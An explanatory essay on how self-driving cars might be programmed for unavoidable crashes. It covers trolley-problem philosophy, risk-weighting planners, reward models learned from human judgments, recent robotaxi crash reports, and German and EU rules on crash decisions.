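# Machine ethics for self-driving cars: learning crash decisions from people's moral judgments and emotions

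## What would a self-driving car have to decide in an unavoidable crash?

In a self-driving car, software uses cameras and other sensors to steer, brake and accelerate in place of a human driver. Machine ethics is the part of AI ethics concerned with how such software ought to behave towards people and how engineers could make it behave that way. Much of the writing on cars deals with the unavoidable-crash choice, in which every available manoeuvre harms someone. Researchers disagree about how often such choices arise in real traffic, but if one does, the car's response will depend on software that people wrote or trained beforehand. Nyholm (2018), in *The ethics of crashes with self-driving cars*, argues that these cars may become much safer than ordinary ones but cannot be perfectly safe, so somebody has to program them for crashes.

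Suppose a car's brakes fail as it nears a crossing where two pedestrians are walking against the signal. Its only options are to stay on course and kill both of them, or to swerve into a barrier and kill its one passenger. This brake-failure case deliberately leaves out details such as age and occupation, but it still sets two considerations against each other that people weigh differently. There are more pedestrians than passengers, but the pedestrians are the ones who broke the rules. The passenger may also feel entitled to some protection from a car she paid to ride in.

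### From a runaway tram to a fleet of cars

The case descends from a philosophy paper about abortion, *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot, 1967). Foot imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. She compared the driver with a judge who can stop a murderous riot only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Each could sacrifice one life to save five, yet most people would have the driver steer towards the one man and would be appalled if the judge framed the innocent man.

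Foot wanted to know why. The doctrine in her title holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect, even when it would be wrong to aim at that harm. She came to prefer an explanation based on negative duties, which are duties not to injure people, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. The tram driver will breach a negative duty whatever he does, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be injuring one man to help others, and the duty to help is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Judith Jarvis Thomson later named the puzzle the trolley problem, and philosophers have been adding variants ever since.

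A car with failed brakes looks more like the tram than the courtroom, since it will injure someone either way. Foot's analysis therefore favors steering into the barrier. But it doesn't address the red signal, because the men on her tracks have done nothing wrong. Nyholm (2023) discusses this and other differences between trolley cases and car crashes in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. He cites Frances Kamm and Antti Kauppinen, who both argue that a person whose recklessness created the danger may fairly bear more of the risk. Another difference is that trolley cases stipulate what will happen, whereas a programmer has only probabilities and rough estimates of harm. Foot herself noted that in real life the lone man might find a foothold at the side of the tunnel. Philosophy teachers also tell their students to set aside who would go to prison,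 which is among the first things people ask after a real crash. Under a rule in the German transport ministry's 2017 ethics report, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, accountability moves from the motorist to the manufacturers and operators of the system, and to the public bodies that take the relevant decisions.

The timing of the decision matters at least as much. Foot's driver has seconds to make a single decision, while a car company decides months ahead, with time to deliberate and consult lawyers, but without knowing who will be on the crossing. Nyholm recounts a similar case that Kamm imagined in 1996, in which the makers of a self-driving ambulance had to program it either always to put getting to the hospital quickly first, even if that meant crashing into pedestrians, or never to do so. Anyone who chooses a policy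 like this is responsible for all the cases it covers.

A fleet encounters many more of those cases than a single driver does. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) shows how far one company's software has already driven. Over such distances, shifting risk slightly from passengers to cyclists could produce a steady pattern of harm to cyclists, who would never have agreed to it, even if the shift were too small to notice in any one driver's lifetime. Nyholm also discusses whether every car should have the same "ethics settings" or each owner should choose, a question that doesn't arise in the tram case.

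### How a car gets from its sensors to a manoeuvre

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the chain of modules into which engineers have traditionally split driving. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds, in this case two pedestrians and a barrier. Prediction forecasts where the moving objects will be over the next several seconds. Planning produces the car's trajectory, which is a path with timings. Control converts the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The moral weighting enters mainly at the planning step and can be a hand-written cost function, a rule or a learned policy.

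A cost function gives each candidate trajectory a number, and the planner executes the one with the lowest. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, published a planner of this kind with the ethics written in openly. They define risk as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The program works as follows:

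1. It generates many candidate trajectories and works out, for each, the risk to every road user.
2. It sorts them into classes of validity. A trajectory that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk stays out of consideration unless nothing better exists.
3. It computes a cost for each trajectory in the best class available. Normally this adds up risk, comfort and progress towards the destination. When no valid trajectory is left, only risk counts.
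4. It executes the cheapest, and a moment later starts again.

The risk cost is a weighted sum of the average risk across everyone involved, a measure of how unequally the risk falls on them, and a term based only on the worst harm anyone could suffer. The planner then subtracts something from the average to account for people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule.

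If each death in the brake-failure case is certain and counts as a harm of 1, staying on course gives the two pedestrians and the passenger risks of 1, 1 and 0, an average of 2/3. Swerving gives them risks of 0, 0 and 1, an average of 1/3. The inequality term is 2/3 and the worst harm is 1 for both manoeuvres, so the car swerves because that has the lower average risk. If the planner disregards a share *r* of each pedestrian's risk because they crossed against the signal, the average for staying on course falls to 2(1 − *r*)/3, while the average for swerving remains 1/3. Once *r* exceeds one half, the car stays on course and kills the pedestrians.

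So who dies depends on a single number for fault, chosen by an engineer. Geisslinger and colleagues do not claim to know the right values and want a social consensus to set the weights. In their trial of 2,000 simulated scenarios, they weighted the principles equally and left out responsibility because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

A planner weights road users' risks even if its designers never thought about ethics. If it minimises risk to the car alone, it gives everyone else's risk a weight of zero. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, compared such a planner with one that averages the car's risk and the risk as other road users would see it. Across 683 simulated scenarios of merging, turning and lane-following, the averaging planner accepted about 7 to 9 per cent more risk for the car and cut the risk to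 each of the others by between 8 and 22 per cent. Although nobody in those scenarios faced certain death, the choice of planner changed the risk distribution, meaning how a manoeuvre divides the chance and severity of harm among road users.

Rules instead eliminate options before the car weighs them. In the brake-failure case, a rule never to leave the lane keeps the car on course, while a rule never to hit a pedestrian sends it into the barrier. Rules are easy to state and inspect, but a rule against collisions is no help in an unavoidable crash because it eliminates every option.

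The remaining option is for the car to learn how to act. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a shift from separate modules, which engineers tune for goals only loosely related to good driving, to systems trained as a whole for the final driving behaviour. The car's driving policy is the trained function that turns what it perceives into steering, braking and acceleration. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) divides the training methods into imitation learning, in which the policy copies recorded driving, and reinforcement learning, in which it improves by trial and error against a reward. Engineers find it harder to trace a failure to its cause in these systems than in modular ones.

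Cars on the road today combine these approaches. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a learned model that fuses sensor data, predicts what others will do and generates trajectories, trained in a simulator with rewards and penalties. A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds that part of this model closely resembles what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe. Waymo calls its checking layer a hard backstop against any path that risks a collision, but does not explain what the layer does when every path leads to one. No line of code in the learned model sets the value of a passenger's life, so finding out how the model weighs people requires examining what the training rewarded or testing the model.

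### Moral theories and moral opinions

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of ethics that bear on where the weighting should come from. Normative ethics studies what is right or wrong, whatever people believe, while descriptive ethics studies what people believe is right or wrong. "Most Canadians think the car should take the barrier" is a descriptive claim, which a good survey could confirm or refute. "The car should take the barrier" is a normative claim, which no survey can settle without a further argument for deferring to majorities. The Moral Machine, a website that collected millions of people's verdicts on crash dilemmas, is descriptive research, although the researchers who ran it drew normative lessons from it.

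Two families of normative theory dominate the writing on self-driving cars. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one with the best total outcome, counting everybody equally. In the brake-failure case, they would choose one death over two, unless side effects changed the total. Duty-based theorists, or deontologists, hold that some acts are wrong even when they would improve the total outcome, because of what people owe one another. They can disagree about the brake-failure case. One might follow Foot and choose the least injury, while another might hold that a company may not build a car that sacrifices a passenger who has endangered no one.

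In machine ethics, a developer working top-down writes a theory or set of principles into the program, while one working bottom-up has the program learn a pattern from examples. The two approaches can be combined. Geisslinger and colleagues call their framework top-down but leave its weights open to bottom-up adjustment for different cultures or even individuals, and they plan user studies of which weights people prefer. A descriptive ethical system is much more bottom-up, since it is a program trained to reproduce people's moral judgments instead of applying a stated moral theory.

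Working top-down also has a risk, because a theory can lose most of its content when it is turned into code. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, built a program that takes over when braking can no longer prevent a collision. They coded a "Kantian" version, named after Kant, the best-known duty-based philosopher, and a "utilitarian" one, but few Kantians or utilitarians would recognise their own view in either. The Kantian answer was to stay on course in all 200 of their scenarios, so a program that always stayed on course, whatever the scene, would have scored perfectly, as they acknowledge. The utilitarian answer minimised casualties among pedestrians only.

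### Training data, labels and reward models

Training data are the examples from which a program learns. The brake-failure case could be one of them, stored as a row of numbers representing the two pedestrians ahead, the signal against them, the one passenger, the barrier to the right and the car's speed. The label is the answer attached to the example, perhaps "swerve". Given enough labelled cases, the program adjusts itself until its outputs match the labels, and then produces answers for cases outside the training data.

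What a car learns from human judgments depends on who supplies the labels and what they had in mind. The driving industry already collects human ratings on a large scale, mostly for other purposes. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had trained raters score three possible trajectories for each of a set of rare and difficult scenes from Waymo's driving logs. Each trajectory starts with ten points and loses two for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one for needless braking or inefficiency. At least one of the three must count as appropriate driving. The brake-failure case could not enter such a dataset because it offers no appropriate option, and the scoring scheme has no principle for ranking one person's death against another's.

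Comparisons suit moral questions better than points out of ten, since people often find it easier to say which of two outcomes is worse than to say how bad each one is. From many comparisons a developer can train a reward model, a learned function that scores actions or situations. Mbrice and colleagues use a standard formula for this, in which the probability that a rater prefers manoeuvre A to manoeuvre B is

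P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

where R is the score. If three out of four raters prefer the barrier in the brake-failure case, training pushes the two scores apart until the barrier leads by about 1.1. The scores then act as rewards in reinforcement learning, and the driving policy shifts towards the manoeuvres that people preferred.

The same experiment shows how much the source of the signal can matter. With a reward model trained on human comparisons, the program gave the coded utilitarian answer in 42.5 per cent of test scenarios, compared with 90.3 per cent when it learned from a hand-built reward alone. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that their raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked active swerving, and that the program faithfully learned these preferences. It may not have learned them so faithfully. There were only two raters, and the trained policy never swerved left,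 although left was the correct answer in half the scenarios. No moral view explains an aversion to the left, so the cause may be a reward model fitted to too little data.

A developer who wants to build a descriptive ethical system still faces two questions. One is whether a system trained on people's moral views is fit to decide at all, since those views may be prejudiced, inconsistent or mistaken. The other is which data it should learn from. Questionnaire data are people's answers about what a car should do in a described case. Behavioural data are records of how people drive, on the road or in a simulator. Emotional-response data are bodily or brain signals that researchers use to infer how a person feels about an event. *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control* (2026) explores brain modelling as a basis for a driving reward. These sources could conflict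 even for one person, who might answer "swerve" on a questionnaire about the brake-failure case but steer straight ahead in a simulator.

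## Do such choices arise on real roads?

Many engineers and some philosophers consider the brake-failure case a distraction. David Twohig, a former Waymo executive, calls such dilemmas a myth. According to *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir* (2026), published by the French motoring site Caradisiac, he holds that a self-driving car could not, in theory, reach a point where it can no longer prevent the accident. On this view, a car that slows down whenever its view is blocked or somebody nearby moves unpredictably will always have room to stop, so it never faces such a choice. Caradisiac questioned the claim, adding "Vraiment?" ("Really?") after its summary.

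A car would have to drive very slowly to be able to stop for anything. The transport researcher Noah Goodall (2020) observes in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* that travel at a reasonable speed carries some risk even with faultless hardware and perfect sensing. A machine designed to avoid all risk runs into what engineers call the freezing robot problem.

Nyholm sets out two stronger arguments that philosophers have made for the sceptics' side. Johannes Himmelreich argues that a car moving too fast to avoid a crash is also moving too fast to make a meaningful choice about it. Rebecca Davnall argues that a car in working order should simply brake as hard as it can when somebody is inside its stopping distance, because swerving is always more dangerous. Davnall's rule would settle most emergencies if she is right about the physics, but she sets mechanical faults aside, so the rule doesn't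 cover a car whose brakes have failed. The weakness in Himmelreich's argument is that the car will still steer somewhere in the last second before impact, and its direction will depend on how its planner scores the options, whether or not that counts as a meaningful choice.

Outcomes in traffic are also much less certain than on Foot's tracks. Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, builds her case on the mathematics that she expects self-driving cars to use, the partially observed Markov decision process. The "state" is the true situation, including where everyone is. The car never sees it directly and has only sensor readings, from which it maintains a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state. It acts, takes new readings, updates the belief and acts again. At each step it looks for the policy with the highest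 expected value of

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A car like this makes a long series of small corrections under uncertainty and never faces one choice between two certain deaths. Roff adds that engineers could train it on dilemmas only by running hundreds or thousands of them, and only if somebody had already specified the right answer. She would rather people examined the objectives that engineers give these systems. Her argument disposes of the single dramatic choice, but the moral weighting is still there, inside R.

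Sensors and forecasts can supply the probability of each possible collision, but somebody still has to decide how bad each one would be. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) gives the example of a car that could change lanes to avoid a pedestrian. The car estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that, if so, she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. If the car would hit her whenever she ran out, staying in lane carries a 63 per cent chance of hitting her (0.9 × 0.7), and changing lanes carries a 2 per cent chance of hitting another vehicle. Changing lanes is therefore better unless hitting the other vehicle would be more than 31.5 times as bad as hitting the pedestrian.

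Etzioni and Etzioni (2017), in *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, call trolley cases extreme outliers and think it a grievous error to build the ethics of AI on them. They cite 77 injuries and 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. Defant (2026), in *Driverless Cars and Human Error*, puts the death rate at 1.19 for 2024. At that rate, someone who drove 12,000 miles a year would drive for about 7,000 years per death, and presumably few of those deaths involve a choice between victims. But a fleet drives much more than one person does, and over Waymo's 200 million miles, the average American rate would produce two or three deaths. Dilemmas are rare enough that everyday driving shouldn't be designed around them, but they still merit a plan, just as aircraft designers plan for landings on water.

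### What the crash records contain

Driverless cars now have their own crash record because American companies must report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), including those that send someone to hospital.

One crash comes close to the textbook case. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* reports that on 23 January 2026 a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing only minor injuries. Waymo said in a statement, reposted in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*, that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. The company's simulations suggested that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to a Reuters report relayed in HotNews.ro's *Waymo,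 divizia de mașini autonome a Google, anchetată în urma unui accident*.

Goodall opened his 2016 paper with a similar scene, in which a child runs out from behind a rock and the car must hit either the child or the entrance to a tunnel. In Santa Monica the car braked, and its speed when it reached the child was what mattered. NHTSA is investigating whether the car had been driving cautiously enough beforehand, given the school and the time of day.

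In three serious crashes involving Waymos in summer 2026, another vehicle hit a person before anything hit the Waymo. In Los Angeles, a car struck a woman pushing a cart across Venice Boulevard, then swerved into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to both ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) and The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*, which summarises Waymo's report to NHTSA. In Miami Beach, a car making a U-turn knocked down a cyclist and sent the bicycle into a Waymo that had already stopped, according to the company report reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In Dallas, a man died after a car hit him and he hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after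 being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

In other cases, the car failed to notice something or to follow a plain rule. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because they had illegally passed stopped school buses. In *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, the transport campaigner Hatlestad (2026) recounts that California barred the company from the state's freeways in November 2026 after three of its cars drove into an active construction closure. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* describes a 2023 crash in San Francisco, in which a hit-and-run driver threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The car braked hard but ran over her, then followed its instruction to pull over after a collision and dragged her 20 feet. A rule for weighing lives would not have prevented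 the dragging, because the software had not detected that she was under the car.

None of these accounts describes a car choosing between victims. They cover only a few prominent crashes, so they cannot show that no car has ever made such a choice. A crash report might well miss one, because it describes the vehicles' movements and the injuries, while evidence of a choice would be in the trajectories that the planner scored and rejected.

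### What the trolley comparison is good for

Some philosophers object to trolley cases on grounds other than realism. Nyholm quotes Allen Wood, who thinks the only real moral issue in many of them is how anyone allowed the situation to arise. Wood admired the novelist Dorothy Allison's answer to a dilemma about a single lifeboat, which was to ask why nobody had provided more. NHTSA's Santa Monica inquiry is similar, since it concerns what the car did before the child appeared.

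Geoff Keeling defends the comparison by treating trolley cases as idealisations, like the ideal gas law, which is useful even though it does not describe every actual gas. People can learn from the brake-failure case how much a passenger's safety should count against a pedestrian's, even if they don't expect the case to happen. Goodall uses such cases as stress tests. Suppose a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A policy of minimising harm would always have the car hit the rider with the helmet, because he is more likely to survive, and many people would find it unfair to penalise him for his caution. A designer who had thought only about ordinary traffic might never notice this consequence.

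Nyholm takes a position between the two camps. He argues that the trolley comparison is misleading on its own because it leaves out risk, fault and legal responsibility, but that identifying these omissions is a good way to find what matters in real crashes. He also reports that Dietmar Hübner and Lucie White find direct help in the early trolley papers, particularly in the distinction between people already involved in a dangerous situation and bystanders whom the car would have to draw into it.

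At the Paris motor show in 2016, Christoph von Hugo of Mercedes said that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside them first. After an outcry, he said his remarks had been taken out of context and that Mercedes had not decided. His first answer mattered to pedestrians even if none of them ever met a car with failed brakes, because a preference for passengers could also affect ordinary driving.

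### Risk in ordinary driving

Goodall's main reply to the sceptics is that ordinary driving involves choices about risk. Where a car sits in its lane, how much room it leaves a pedestrian and how closely it follows the vehicle in front all carry some risk of a crash, and somebody bears that risk. Human drivers make these choices by habit and instinct, but in self-driving cars the same software controls them across a whole fleet.

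He takes an example from a Google patent. A self-driving car in the middle lane of a freeway has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. To reduce the total danger, it moves away from the truck and towards the small car. Over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes and drivers of small cars slightly more, though nobody asked either group. If people on low incomes own most of the small cars, the policy also unintentionally shifts harm towards the poor.

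A second Google patent gives illustrative numbers for a similar decision, in which a car stuck behind a truck could edge into the left lane to see the traffic light. Each risk's penalty is its magnitude multiplied by its probability. Hitting a pedestrian there has a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 per cent, for a penalty of 1. Being hit by an oncoming vehicle has a magnitude of 20,000 and a probability of 0.01 per cent, for a penalty of 2. Hitting a pedestrian therefore counts as five times as bad as being hit by an oncoming vehicle, even in a scene where nobody is facing death.

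### How one planner divides the risk

Geisslinger and colleagues, whose planner appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, built it for everyday margins like these as well as for emergencies. To estimate the probability of a collision, a neural network forecasts each road user's path as a most likely position with a bell curve of uncertainty around it, and the program works out the chance that the car's own path will meet it. For the harm, the program starts from the change in speed that each party would undergo. When A and B collide, the change for A is

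Δv(A) = closing speed × m(B) / (m(A) + m(B))

where m is mass. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 94 per cent of the closing speed and the car's by about 6 per cent. A formula fitted to American crash data then turns the speed change and the point of impact into a harm score, based on the probability of a serious injury. People inside vehicles have one version of the formula, and pedestrians and cyclists have another. Age and sex play no part. Since the danger to a person varies along a trajectory, the planner uses its highest value.

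The planner uses five principles: minimising total risk, which comes from utilitarianism; priority for the worst-off, which comes from the political philosopher John Rawls; equal treatment; responsibility; and a maximum acceptable risk. The planner assigns every motor vehicle a small share of responsibility, however well its driver behaves, because heavy and fast vehicles cause most of the danger on the road. The maximum acceptable risk prevents the car from, for example, overtaking a cyclist in a tight spot when it could wait behind.

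In the 2,000 simulated scenarios, Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the car's own risk and a standard one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the car's own risk was similar under their planner and the selfish one, but theirs markedly lowered the risk to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated accidents, however, the total harm to other road users was about the same under these two planners. The researchers attributed this to the small number of accidents and to inaccuracies in the risk model. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the planner redistributes estimated risk than that it reduces injuries.

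Later work has criticised and extended the planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues object that it estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. A driver with a self-driving car in her blind spot cannot predict that it is about to cut in front of her, so the manoeuvre is riskier for her than the car would estimate from its sensors. They also say the planner ignores differences in how badly a collision would hurt each party. That criticism seems too harsh, because the planner's harm formula depends on mass. In their simulations, a car that accounted for other drivers' uncertainty merged into a narrow gap when those drivers could easily predict its path and dropped back to a wider one when they could not. The researchers had to assign the levels of uncertainty by hand, because models of what other drivers expect are still at an early stage. A car that considered only other people's risk did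 worst overall, because it put itself in considerable danger for little extra benefit to them.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) applies the idea to cars that learn by trial and error, and argues that they should anticipate ethical problems in everyday traffic so fewer crises arise. This position is close to Twohig's, except that the paper treats slowing down early as an ethical decision in its own right.

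### The cyclist and the passenger

Suppose a self-driving car with one passenger is about to overtake a cyclist. Path A passes close to the cyclist. Path B gives the cyclist more room but takes the car closer to oncoming traffic. The risks on the planner's scale are as follows.

| | Cyclist | Passenger | Total | Worst-off person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| Path B | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.014 | 0.007 |

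A car that minimises total risk takes path A, while one that protects the worst-off person takes path B. Over 10,000 such passes, path B would reduce the expected harm to cyclists by 30 units and increase it for passengers by 50, where one unit is the worst harm a person can suffer. Both policies are defensible, and both sets of figures come from the same sensors and forecasts.

A developer who wants to respect both principles has to weight them. Let *w* be the weight on total risk and 1 − *w* the weight on the risk to the worst-off person. The weighted risk is then 0.010 + 0.002*w* for path A and 0.007 + 0.007*w* for path B. These are equal when *w* is 0.6, so the car passes close to the cyclist if *w* is higher and gives the cyclist more room if it is lower.

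Even a choice that looks technical can move this tipping point. Geisslinger and colleagues use the average risk instead of the total, so that the number of people present does not distort the balance between principles. This raises the tipping point from 0.6 to 0.75, so a car with *w* set at 0.7 would switch from path A to path B. Unlike this simple version, their planner also ignores probability in its worst-off term. If the worst possible injury is the same on both paths, that term drops out, and the car takes path B as long as inequality counts for more than one-eighth as much as average risk. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.008 per person would rule out path A before any weighing, but somebody would have to choose that limit too.

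Geisslinger and colleagues suggest the safety level of today's human drivers as a first indication of where that threshold might lie. Franziska Poszler, one of the three, later proposed a fuller decision model, and her *Integrating ethical principles into AI systems* (2024) accompanies it with a list of value-laden terms that engineers still need to specify. Cyclists and passengers may want different values. According to *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025), road users and policymakers may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently. Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair, whose book on these dilemmas Hölzer (2025) reviews in *Enter Technico*, think the public has to decide whom to save. The room the cyclist gets depends on whether *w* is 0.5 or 0.7, and the arithmetic doesn't determine which it should be.

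## Where could a developer find the moral basis for the choice?

Car companies have a good reason to want somebody else to settle these weights. In *Ethics for Robots*, a philosopher's guide to programming moral decisions, Leben (2019) notes that any answer makes a terrible headline. After von Hugo's remark in Paris, the *Daily Mail* said that Mercedes cars would run over a child. Leben suggests that if von Hugo had promised to protect pedestrians, the headline would have been that your car could kill you. A developer could take the weights from a moral theory, the law, the car's owner or the public. These sources can send the car in different directions in the brake-failure case, and they leave different people answerable for the deaths.

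### A moral theory written into the program

Casualty minimisation is the easiest theory to program, and it sends the car into the barrier. It does not specify how many serious injuries are as bad as a death, or whether the red signal matters.

A duty not to redirect harm gives the opposite result. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Leben explains that many duty-based philosophers think it is wrong to push someone in front of a train but not wrong to let a train hit him. On that view, it may also be wrong to pull a switch that sends the train towards one person instead of five. The two pedestrians are already in the car's path and the passenger is not in danger, so a car following this duty would stay on course and kill them. Foot would disagree, because she thought the driver in her tram example would injure someone whichever way he steered.

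This duty is also harder to program than it looks, because an engineer has to define the course the car must stay on. A car that "did nothing" on a bend would leave the road. The course could be the lane, the planned route or the direction the wheels are pointing, and each definition protects different people.

Leben prefers the maximin rule, which he takes from Rawls, who asked what principles people would accept if they did not know which member of society they would be. The rule is to choose the action whose worst-off person does as well as possible. For collisions, Leben measures how well people do by their chance of survival. He thinks morality evolved to help self-interested creatures cooperate, and he argues that maximin does this best.

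In the brake-failure case, the two pedestrians and the passenger have survival chances of 0, 0 and 1 if the car stays on course, and 1, 1 and 0 if it swerves. The lowest chance is 0 either way, so maximin produces a tie. Leben breaks the tie with a refinement called leximin, which sets aside one worst-off person from each outcome and compares the people who remain. Staying on course leaves 0 and 1, while swerving leaves 1 and 1, so the car swerves. Leben had previously favoured a version that sets aside everyone tied at the bottom. Under that version, everyone left in either outcome has a chance of 1, so the choice would have to be random.

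Leben's rule and casualty minimisation give the same answer here, but a small change in the odds would make them differ. If each pedestrian had a 10 per cent chance of surviving a collision and the passenger had a 5 per cent chance of surviving the barrier, staying on course would lead to 1.8 expected deaths and swerving to 0.95. The worst-off person's chance of survival would be 10 per cent if the car stayed on course and 5 per cent if it swerved. Under Leben's rule, the car would therefore hit the pedestrians, even though this would result in 0.85 more expected deaths.

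The economist John Harsanyi drew a different lesson from Rawls's thought experiment. He held that someone who might turn out to be anybody should want the best average prospects. If she had an equal chance of being each of the three people, her risk of death would be 60 per cent if the car stayed on course and about 32 per cent if it swerved, so it is hard to see why she would want it to stay on course. Leben objects that averaging lets the happiness of many people outweigh the suffering of one. That is a serious worry when many small pleasures could outweigh a life, but here there are lives on both sides.

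The passenger usually has a seat belt and an airbag, so Leben's rule tends to favour people outside the car. He gives the example of a driver in Clearwater, Florida, who skidded on standing water in 2008 and hit a bus shelter, killing a 72-year-old man who was waiting out the rain. If a computer had been driving and could still steer, Leben would have wanted it to turn away from the shelter, even at some risk to the driver.

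Leben proposes putting the rule into a car with a "harm field", in which the destination attracts the car's path and each obstacle repels it with a strength that depends on the harm to the worst-off person in that collision. Each obstacle gets only one number, so the barrier and the pedestrians repel the car equally and the tie comes back. A strong enough pull from the destination can also overcome the repulsion, which Leben admits and accepts. He predicts that a utilitarian car would have fewer collisions in total but his would have fewer fatal ones, and he suggests comparing the two over millions of simulated interactions.

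A company is answerable for whichever moral theory it picks. It can cite Rawls in its defence, but other philosophers would have recommended a different choice.

### Laws and official codes

A company that follows the law has a better excuse, provided the law gives an answer. Germany made an early attempt at an answer in 2016, when its transport minister appointed a commission of philosophers, lawyers, engineers, car-industry executives and a Catholic bishop, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) produced 20 rules. Under these rules, manufacturers should design cars so that dilemmas do not arise. If harm is unavoidable, human life comes before animals and property. Rule 9 prohibits any distinction between people based on personal features such as age, gender or physical condition.

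The rules are less clear about whether the number of victims should matter. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against one another, but adds that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". A car that swerves into the barrier seems to offset the passenger against the pedestrians, yet it also follows a general policy of reducing injuries. The two parts of the rule may be compatible because a company sets the policy before anyone knows who will be riding and who will be walking. The policy can therefore lower everyone's risk, whereas swerving at the crossing harms one particular person to spare two others.

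Rule 9 also forbids people who help create a traffic risk from sacrificing those who do not. This favours hitting the barrier if the pedestrians count as uninvolved, which is doubtful because they walked into traffic against a red signal.

In Rule 8, the commission concedes that nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. It notes that a human driver who killed one person to save several would be acting unlawfully, but would not necessarily be culpable. A court judges culpability after the event, for one driver in one emergency, and the commission saw no ready way to turn such judgments into instructions written in advance. This is a fair account of why the problem is hard, but the car's software must still determine where to steer if the brakes fail.

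Germany followed the code with a statute in 2021. According to the Library of Congress (2021), it requires an autonomous vehicle to have an accident avoidance system and a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate the vehicle at any time. A supervisor could do little in the last second before the crossing. According to bidt, a Bavarian digitalisation research institute, German guidelines and law protect third parties and vulnerable road users and bar decisions based on personal characteristics. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, refers to the act's "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas. The term fits the brake-failure case, where age and sex are not factors and a ban on using them rules out neither manoeuvre.

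A 2022 European Union regulation on approving fully automated vehicles sets binding rules for crash choices. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, when a risk to one life or another is unavoidable, the driving system "shall not provide for any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The protection of people outside the vehicle also "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it, so a car that followed von Hugo's first answer could not comply. The strategy for avoiding or mitigating a crash "should", rather than "shall", take account of how vulnerable the road users are.

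These rules do not allow the car to stay on course on the ground that its passenger matters more. They might allow it to do so on the ground that the pedestrians were at fault, because crossing on red is something they did and probably not a personal characteristic. Other provisions favour hitting the barrier. The system must minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and two deaths look like a greater risk than one, but the regulation has no formula for adding up risks to different people. If the brakes fail, the car must try to stop in the safest possible place with whatever braking it has left.

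*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but did not change their wording on crashes. Until then, a manufacturer could register only 1,500 vehicles of each fully automated type a year in the EU. The amendment lifted that limit first for automated valet parking, where cars move very slowly and a choice between lives is unlikely.

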